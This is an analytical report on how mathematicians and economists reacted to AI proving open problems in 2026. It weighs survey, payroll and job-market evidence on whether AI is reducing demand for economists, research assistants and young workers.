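Two days after the release, the hosts of Proofs and Prompts published *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of short reactions, and invited readers to add more. They wanted a snapshot of the community's "gut feeling". Contributors give only their names, without a university or career stage, to show that they are all in this together. This makes it hard to compare the views of professors and students.

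The first six contributors cover a wide range. Roman Sauer found that one of his favourite techniques, and two papers built on it, had turned up in "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. He concluded that mathematicians should greatly expand their idea of what they do, because retreating to whatever still seems human would leave them with a shrinking role. Xiaolei Wu read the section on group theory and found almost all the field's major open problems there. Wu had expected this, but perhaps a year later. Some colleagues were still claiming that the solved problems in their own fields weren't very important.

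Henry Bradford felt disoriented and worried most about young people, who may no longer have a reason to put in the years of effort they need before they can contribute anything. Nicholas Williams thought human understanding must remain the goal but was sad for people who like solving problems. Henry Wilton was angry and called the release a tsunami for which mathematicians had no time to prepare. They had built up their open problems over decades or centuries and used them to measure progress and set long-term goals.

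One person can have several of these reactions at once, so a survey with a single scale from worried to pleased would miss most of them. On 7 October Aaronson described on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, how his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the same university, reacted to the October release. It included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked for many years to prove. If the conjecture is true, then for many optimisation problems it is too hard to compute an approximation even slightly better than the one a standard method gives. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI's help, but she thought there was plenty to learn from "the aliens". She could also feel vindicated, since many colleagues had doubted that the conjecture was true.

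Opinions were still mixed in December. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026), an essay on Aaronson's blog, describes a mood of "fascination and unease" among researchers. Braverman wants mathematicians to decide what they will make happen, and dislikes the usual question of what will happen to mathematics because it turns them into spectators. Others had been more hopeful in September. *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) followed a gloomy talk on the end of mathematics with a positive plan for its institutions, though Litt expects a "radical rethinking" of the profession. *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (Loh, 2026) concludes that mathematics and every other industry will have too few people for the work that needs doing.

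### How these mathematicians came to be counted

| Group | Size | How people joined |
|---|---|---|
| Fields medallists' declaration | 25, then over 7,200 | Medallists wrote it, and others who agreed added their names |
| Association for Human Mathematics | 808 | Made public promises about their use of AI |
| *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* | Over 100 | Sent a few lines to a blog within days of the release |

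People with something to say were more likely to join each group, so none of the groups shows what share of mathematicians are unsettled. As one would expect, more people signed a letter than joined an association that restricts how they work. The ratio was about nine to one, so mathematicians who share a broad concern may still disagree about what to do.

*News, rumors, gossip*, a post about a mathematics conference in August, reports that some people there wanted total opposition to AI or a moratorium. The author thought that almost everyone at the conference hated the AI industry, yet all four colleagues the author had lunch with one day paid for commercial AI services and used them in moderation for research. Four people are too few to show how common this is, but someone can dislike the companies, use their products and worry about students at the same time.

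Mathematicians had also begun to organise around their concerns well before the autumn. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) dates from 2 June, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Tao notes that its organisers consulted more widely than the medallists could. Endorsement by a representative body is better evidence of broad support than a list of volunteers, though asking mathematicians individually would be better still.

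### Three economists on their own future

Joshua Gans, Tyler Cowen and Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham have written about what AI will do to economists, and all three are more hopeful than the medallists.

Gans expects other knowledge workers to follow mathematicians because AI breaks jobs into tasks, and people everywhere will have to put the jobs back together. He has experimented with his own work, writing about 40 papers with AI since OpenAI released its o1 model in late 2024, and has often wondered what it is all for. He suggests that writing so much may be his way of coping. But working with AI over the past year has convinced him that people will still have a role.

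Gans is less sympathetic to the medallists' sadness. In his reply to their letter, he argues that offering a million dollars for a solution is an odd way to show that the search matters more than the answer. He adds that mathematicians had worked on the Navier–Stokes equations since the nineteenth century, so any benefits of the search should have arrived by now. When Grigori Perelman solved another of the prize problems in 2002, he notes, nobody lamented the loss, and the profession awarded Perelman a Fields Medal. This is a fair point about any single problem, but the October release solved hundreds, which is closer to what upset Wilton.

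Gans also thinks AI could change when people do research. Mathematicians prove many theorems in case somebody needs them later, which he calls "presearch". If an AI can prove a theorem on demand, they have less reason to prove it beforehand. Furman's three-hour paper on the minimum wage suggests that some economic research could also wait until a minister asks for it. Data would still have to be collected in advance, because nobody can compare employment before and after a new law without earlier records.

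The medallists think the outcome depends largely on the people who control AI, while Cowen thinks it depends more on how well mathematicians adapt. If explaining a machine's proof is so valuable, mathematics departments can reward people who do it with pay, status and promotions. This would also address Doğan's and Bessis's complaint about incentives. Cowen expects that AI will one day write better columns and blog posts than he does, and thinks it is likewise up to him to find another way to contribute.

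His hopes for economic science rest on a distinction by the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat between effects people see and effects they overlook. Economists can already see the status they stand to lose, but they cannot yet see most of the benefits. That is a good reason for them not to trust their gloom too much, but it is not evidence that the benefits will be large or that the people who lose status will share in them.

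Goldsmith-Pinkham is optimistic mainly because of what he has done with AI, such as rebuilding his mortgage study, and because AI could make replication easy. In March he still left the choice of question and research design to economists, so his case for optimism would weaken if AI learned to make those choices well.

All three have established careers and large audiences, so they can treat a change in their work as an interesting problem, while a research assistant may have to consider leaving the profession. If juniors are the most exposed, as Furman believes, readers can learn little about those most at risk from the public debate among economists.

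### What economists have been asked

Economists have also issued a joint statement about AI, but it concerns everyone's work. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘We are driving in the fog’* that more than 200 economists signed "We Must Act Now" in July. Sixteen of them had won a Nobel prize, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's chief economists signed too. The signatories agreed that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now so that AI complements people and benefits society.

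Daron Acemoglu of MIT, long a rigorous sceptic of claims about AI and productivity, signed a statement that Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford helped to organise, although many of Acemoglu's projections had puzzled Brynjolfsson. Serious concern about the economy therefore extends beyond AI enthusiasts. But the signatories do not necessarily fear for their own jobs, since an economist can expect AI to displace millions of office workers and still feel safe.

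A separate 2026 study, also about the whole economy, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts and 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Asking a fixed group the same questions is better than counting signatures, because people who are unsure or unworried also get to answer. But with only 69 economists, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, even if they had been a random sample of the profession.

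The survey of how many economists regularly use coding agents is closer to their own work, but it measures use rather than unease, and a heavy user can also be uneasy, as Gans shows. The RIETI commentary says that economists do not seem to expect to be replaced, but this is an impression and is not based on a count.

The wording of a better survey would matter. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed jobs are to AI. Two use records of what people do with AI models. The other three, which rely on experts' judgement, ChatGPT's own assessment or job advertisements, give systematically higher results. Economists might likewise answer differently if asked what AI could do in their job than if asked what they use it for, and neither answer would show whether they expect to lose the job.

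When Aaronson introduced Braverman's essay on 4 December, he asked readers to fill in a survey on how FOCS, one of the two main conferences in theoretical computer science, should change now that AI can prove theorems better than people. The survey was still open, and readers of a blog about AI and mathematics may well have stronger views than their colleagues.

The typical economist's opinion is unknown, and the typical mathematician's is only a little clearer. Unease is widespread among mathematicians in the sense that thousands of them, including some who welcomed AI, have put their names to it. At most a few dozen economists have given direct evidence about their own profession, and many of them are enthusiastic about AI tools. A random survey of 400 economists would have a margin of error of about five percentage points if nearly all of them replied. It would have to include research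 assistants and doctoral students, who are easy to miss if the sample is drawn from a list of professors.

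## Hiring of economists and forecasts of demand

Whether AI increases or reduces economists' work depends largely on how much more analysis people would want if it were cheaper. A simple model shows what must be true for employment to rise.

Suppose AI cuts both the labour that goes into an analysis and its price by a factor of *k*. The elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If *e* is the same at every price, customers buy *k*^*e* times as many analyses. Each takes only 1/*k* as much labour, so employment changes by a factor of

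*k*^*e* ÷ *k* = *k*^(*e* − 1)

If *k* = 4, each analysis needs a quarter of the labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy twice as many analyses and employment halves. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy eight times as many and employment doubles. With an elasticity of exactly 1, employment does not change.

Economists call the second case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Anyone who expects cheaper analysis to create work for economists is assuming an elasticity above 1, but in some trades it is well below 1. EconoTimes reports that Furman has used farmers and accountants to show how differently technology can affect the demand for labour. People don't eat twice as much when food is half the price, so better machinery left farms needing far fewer workers. But when calculation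 became cheaper, businesses found many more things to calculate.

If ten people can do the work of 35, as Furman estimates for the CEA, each person produces 3.5 times as much. The council would keep its size only if the White House wanted 3.5 times as much work from it. The council doesn't sell its memos, but the staff time each one takes can stand in for a price. With an elasticity of demand of 0.5, the council would then need about 19 people, and with 1.5 about 65. Mulligan's offices, which needed more economists once research became faster, would be an example of an elasticity above 1. Neither case is strong evidence about the profession as a whole, because a bank, a ministry and a president can respond differently to faster analysis.

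### When AI can do only part of the work

The formula assumes that AI speeds up every part of an analysis equally. Suppose instead that an analysis takes 70 hours of junior work on data, code and drafting, and 30 hours of senior work on choosing the question, meeting the client and judging the result. AI cuts the junior work to seven hours and leaves the senior work unchanged. The total falls from 100 hours to 37, so *k* is 2.7, not 10. Even if the junior work took no time, *k* would be only 3.3.

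The table shows how demand for labour changes if an hour of either kind costs the same and the price falls in line with total hours.

| Hours of work | Before AI | After AI, elasticity 0.5 | After AI, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 70 | 12 | 31 |
| Senior | 30 | 49 | 133 |
| Total | 100 | 61 | 164 |

In the last column, total work rises by 64%, so the Jevons paradox holds for the profession as a whole, but junior work still falls by more than half. Mulligan could therefore be right that cheaper research increases the need for economists, and Sahm could also be right to worry about beginners.

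Senior economists take many years to train, so it may also be impossible to increase their work from 30 hours to 133. If it stayed at 30 hours, the number of analyses could not grow, and junior work would fall to seven hours regardless of demand. Clients would then bid up senior economists' fees, so the price of an analysis might hardly fall.

Demand for economic analysis can also grow without increasing the demand for economists. A minister's adviser who asks Claude ten questions a day uses far more analysis than before, but may not hire anyone to produce it.

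*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for job openings, and demand for firms' products determines the number of openings. AI added 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when the elasticity of that demand was low, but almost nothing when it was high. When AI was much cheaper than people, firms mostly laid people off. As its price approached human wages, the layoffs stopped, but AI continued to take the new openings. The AI applicants can find vacancies instantly, which exaggerates their advantage, and the model does not represent economists in particular. But the results suggest that a count of layoffs could miss much of AI's effect.

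### Forecasts of research output

EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) describes estimates by Ben Jones and co-authors of how much AI could increase scientists' research output. Broad adoption of current AI could double output in some fields. If AI did all the work that requires no physical activity, output could rise three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, where laboratory work would still limit researchers, and as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics.

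The article gives no figure for economics, but most economists, like statisticians, do not need a laboratory. If each economist produced twice as much and the elasticity of demand were 0.5, employment would fall by 29%. If each produced 15 times as much, it would fall by 74%. Demand for academic papers may be even less elastic, because universities compete for places in a few leading journals, which are unlikely to publish 15 times as many articles.

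Alex Imas and co-authors, whose work the same article covers, ask when the effects might arrive. They distinguish AI that is competent at individual tasks, such as writing and coding, from AI agents that can coordinate with one another inside a firm. The first would change wages and prices gradually, much as in the formula. The second could change employment and wages abruptly once agents passed a critical threshold. Furman's team of ten still coordinates through meetings and conversations. If agents could take over that work too, an estimate based on the tasks AI can do today would understate the effects.

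### The Pennsylvania forecast

The most specific forecast about the profession comes from University of Pennsylvania researchers, who say private demand for new economics PhDs could halve. Stenlund gives no method or date for the figure, so it is unclear whether the researchers modelled demand, asked employers or extrapolated from the share of tasks that AI can do.

Under the formula, a halving would occur if AI made economists twice as productive and clients wanted no more analysis than before. It would also occur if economists became four times as productive and the elasticity were 0.5, or ten times as productive and the elasticity were about 0.7. If the elasticity were 1 or more, no gain in productivity would cause a halving. The forecast is therefore plausible even if AI remains far from replacing economists completely, but it cannot be right if the Jevons paradox holds for this group.

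Halving private firms' demand for new economics PhDs would cut total demand by less than half, because many of them take jobs elsewhere. The University of Arkansas report *Survey of the Labor Market for New Ph.D. Hires in Economics* (Kamal, Jebaraj and Kali, 2026) found that 56.7% of those who got jobs for 2025–26 went to academic institutions. Even if private firms had hired all the others, halving their demand would have removed about 22% of the jobs. The true share would be lower, since central banks and government departments also hire new PhDs.

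### How many economists use AI

Economists seem to have taken up AI faster than most people. In his Emory lecture, Goldsmith-Pinkham cited a US Census Bureau survey in which 25% of firms had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. He also cited a nationally representative survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, in which 61% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI at least sometimes and about 40% used it at work. But they used it in only 5% of their working hours on average. By comparison, 39% of economists in the survey mentioned earlier regularly used coding agents, which are more demanding than chatbots.

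The 5% figure helps explain why AI's effects on the wider economy are hard to find. If AI doubled what people produce in those hours, total output would rise by only about 5%. The change is much larger for an economist who hands most of the coding to an agent.

Maryam Feyzollahi and Nima Rafizadeh, then doctoral students, compared the writing style of articles published in 25 leading economics journals over 24 years and found a marked and accelerating use of language models, according to UMass Amherst's *Study Finds Accelerating Adoption of AI Language Models in Economics Research Papers*.

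Writing style reveals only some AI use, however. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, searched working papers for statements that the authors had used AI. Almost none had one in early 2023, but about one in five did in July–October 2026. Four-fifths of the statements that gave enough detail described coding, data work, analysis or derivation, not just help with the writing. Fourie also ran a detector of AI-like prose, which flagged only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use. Using an agent to clean a dataset, for example, doesn't affect the prose of the introduction. Many authors who use AI probably don't mention it, so the true share is likely higher than one in five.

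### Research assistants

Fourie mainly asked whether AI is replacing the assistants whom economists thank in their acknowledgements. He collected 56,585 records from 24 series of working papers issued between January 2015 and October 2026. For papers since 2023, he compared those that disclosed AI use with those by the same economist that did not. This controls for lasting differences between economists, such as how much funding they have or how readily they thank people.

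Economists named 0.548 more assistants in papers that disclosed AI use than in their other papers. That is a large difference compared with the average of 0.83 in papers without a disclosure. The papers that disclosed AI use were also about a tenth longer, mostly because of their appendices. Authors who used AI only for writing named no more assistants than usual, while those who used it for coding, data or analysis named 0.679 more.

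Fourie explains this with a version of the demand model for a single project. AI reduces the hours an assistant needs for each task but also makes extra tasks worth doing, such as adding a second dataset or running more checks. Total hours rise if the project grows by a larger factor than the hours per task fall. For instance, if AI halves the time per task, the project has to more than double in size.

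The comparison can't show that AI led economists to hire assistants. A large, well-funded project may have more assistants and more use for AI, even if neither causes the other. Authors who write detailed acknowledgements may also be more likely to mention both assistants and AI. Acknowledgements don't record how long someone worked, so a student who spent a week may count the same as one who spent a year.

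In the 23 series published by institutions, the share of papers with any assistant in the acknowledgements has stayed between 27% and 32% since 2022, while AI disclosures have risen from zero to about one paper in six. If everyone who disclosed AI use had stopped using assistants, a share of 30% would have fallen to about 25%, which Fourie would have noticed. If half of them had, it would have fallen only to 27.5%, within the usual range. The figures are evidence against wholesale replacement of assistants, but AI may have replaced a modest number. The figures also lag, because an assistant acknowledged in a 2026 paper may have done the work a year or two earlier.

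AI had made research easier, but by March neither the number of NBER working papers nor submissions to top economics journals had risen above trend, as the labour economist Dube (2026) pointed out in *Arin Dube Thread*. He argued that AI can substitute for good research assistants but not for good ideas, and that a shortage of assistants had never held economists back. The longer appendices that Fourie found suggest that economists, at least those who disclose AI use, may be using some of the time saved to put more work into each paper instead of writing more of them.

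### Academic hiring

The job market for new economics PhDs has become much worse. Full-time academic postings for economists in the US halved between 2019 and 2025, according to a Financial Times article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Soumaya Keynes on the bleak labor market for economists*. Listings fell by more in 2025 than in the Great Recession. Wendy Stock of Montana State University thought the market could be one of the toughest ever.

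The 2026–27 season is still under way. The American Economic Association's *Committee on the Job Market*, which includes Stock, released its webinar for this year's candidates in October. The last complete season is 2025–26. Before it began, the committee asked departments about their hiring plans, and *Survey of hiring plans of U.S. Economics Departments* (Cawley, Perlman and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 239 economics departments. The committee gives the earlier figures for each type of department only as changes, so those in the table were calculated from the changes.

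| Assistant professors hired per department | All | PhD-granting | Master's highest | Bachelor's highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 0.81 | 1.24 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 2024–25 | 0.69 | 1.06 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 2025–26 (planned) | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

Planned hiring was down 25% from the previous year and 36% from two years earlier. Nearly 30% of departments had frozen hiring. More than half of those freezes had begun in 2025, and no department with a freeze expected it to end in time for the season.

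The committee ran the survey to find out how financial and political shocks had affected demand. Congress had raised the tax on investment income at universities with large endowments per student. The government had cut or suspended research grants, reduced what it pays towards universities' overheads, and made it harder for foreign students to get visas. PhD-granting departments, which tend to depend more on research money, planned 38% fewer hires than the year before, while bachelor's colleges planned 10% fewer. Grant cuts would produce this pattern, and in principle so would AI that helps with research more than with teaching. But the survey closed on 7 October 2025, almost exactly a year before OpenAI's October release.

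The Arkansas survey by Kamal and colleagues also found a decline. The 147 institutions that replied had hired 125 new PhDs into tenure-track posts (which can lead to permanent jobs) for 2025–26 and planned to hire 98 for 2026–27, a fall of 22%. Such plans were accurate the year before, when institutions that answered both years' surveys planned 81 tenure-track hires and made 83. Of the institutions that were not hiring, 52.4% cited a lack of vacancies and 33.3% cited long-term budget problems.

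Of 394 new PhDs looking for jobs for 2025–26, 89.6% found one, and the average tenure-track salary was $130,650, almost exactly what employers had forecast. They searched before most of the 2025 hiring freezes began, so the next group may do worse. The share going into academic jobs rose from 50.8% to 56.7% in a year. That fits a weaker market elsewhere, although the two surveys did not cover exactly the same institutions.

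Demand for economists outside universities was weakening for several reasons. A July 2025 New York Times article, quoted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2025), reported that the Trump administration had laid off government economists and frozen hiring. Technology companies needed fewer high-level economists, and other firms had become cautious because of tariffs and the possibility that AI would replace their staff. Betsey Stevenson of the University of Michigan said "the whole thing is kind of a mess" because AI was also affecting the market for highly skilled labour.

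Dartmouth's one-year pause in admissions to its mathematics doctorate is the case that people have linked most directly to AI's success in mathematics. The college said the pause was for a departmental review. That review might consider what AI means for graduates, but universities paused admissions for other reasons long before 2026. Even if AI were behind the pause, the pause would affect the supply of new mathematicians only in the early 2030s, when the students who would have been admitted would have finished.

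### Studies of young workers

Research on the whole American workforce offers more data but is less specific to economists. The Yale Budget Lab's analysis of 14 October found no clear link between AI use and either employment or unemployment. According to EconoTimes, the lab also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival.

The Stanford payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), covers a much narrower group. It uses monthly records of individual workers from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the US, to compare people aged 22 to 25 in occupations more and less exposed to AI. It also controls for shocks that hit a whole firm. If a bank is shrinking, for instance, it may cut both young analysts and young receptionists, and the method does not count that common fall as an effect of AI.

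By September 2025, employment of young workers had fallen 16% in exposed occupations relative to other occupations, while experienced workers' employment had held steady. The team's August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", puts the gap at 19%. These figures are relative, so a gap of 16% could mean that young people's employment fell by 20% in exposed jobs and by 5% in others, or that it stayed the same in exposed jobs and grew by 19% elsewhere.

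The Yale and Stanford results can both be right. If young people in exposed jobs made up 3% of the workforce and 19% of them lost their jobs, total employment would fall by less than 0.6%, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, also points to pockets of disruption that aggregate data don't reveal.

The main dispute is whether AI caused the gap. A review by the research institute Brookings cites work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That timing fits rising interest rates better than it fits AI. Controlling for firm-wide shocks answers part of this objection, but it doesn't account for shocks that affect some jobs more than others within a firm. For example, a company that hired too many young programmers during the pandemic might later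 cut programmers but keep its receptionists.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses more recent data and finds no clear effect. It uses the government's household survey for June to August 2026 to compare unemployment among recent graduates with that among older graduates and young people without a degree. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase that summer.

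This doesn't directly contradict the payroll study. A household survey counts a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café as employed, while the payroll study would record one fewer young analyst. Pay records also cover far more people, so they can reveal smaller changes in narrow groups.

Other evidence suggests that employers are hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing them, as in the simulation when AI cost about as much as people. A Harvard working paper on about 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, described in the Economy League's *Philadelphia’s Career Ladder Isn’t Disappearing*, found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment after firms adopted generative AI, mostly because hiring slowed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise suggests that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment. *AI plays a role in weak labor market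 for college graduates* (Smith, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, concludes that AI has reduced demand for positions in which it completes tasks more efficiently than people.

Yet demand for white-collar workers was rising again in the autumn. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that 4.6% of American jobs were vacant in October, the highest share since May 2024. Finance and professional services, where many private-sector economists work, led the increase. Hiring held steady, so these openings had not yet turned into jobs, and the figures don't show how many were for beginners.

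### What can be attributed to AI so far

AI has clearly changed the way many economists work, but little of the fall in academic hiring up to 2025 can be attributed to it. Universities' financial problems are enough to explain the 2025 hiring freezes, which came before the AI agents that alarmed economists in 2026. Some freezes began in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

Recruitment of economists has fallen faster since 2019 than that of philosophers or linguists, according to the Financial Times article. *Job market update, fall 2026* (Deal, 2026) counted slightly more professor-track jobs in linguistics posted between 1 July and 15 November this year than last year, but the total was still the third-lowest on record, after a decline that began about ten years ago. Linguistics and economics share many financial pressures, but hiring in the two fields might have fallen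 at different rates even without AI.

Outside universities, AI may have reduced hiring of junior economists. The payroll studies make this plausible, since junior economists do the kind of computer-based analysis that AI does well, but none of the studies isolates economists. Some of the effect may come from employers' expectations of AI. A firm that thinks it will need half as many analysts in two years has a reason to stop recruiting now, even if its current AI tools are disappointing. Employers' own explanations are unreliable, as Brookings points out, because an executive would rather blame AI for a hiring freeze than admit to having hired too many people.

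The direct evidence on research assistants is limited to a handful of cases, such as Portes's study, while Fourie's count of acknowledgements has held steady. The 2026–27 season will be more informative about new PhDs because it is the first that employers have planned for with the agents of 2026 available. If university budgets recover over the next few years but job listings do not, lack of money will no longer explain the missing jobs.
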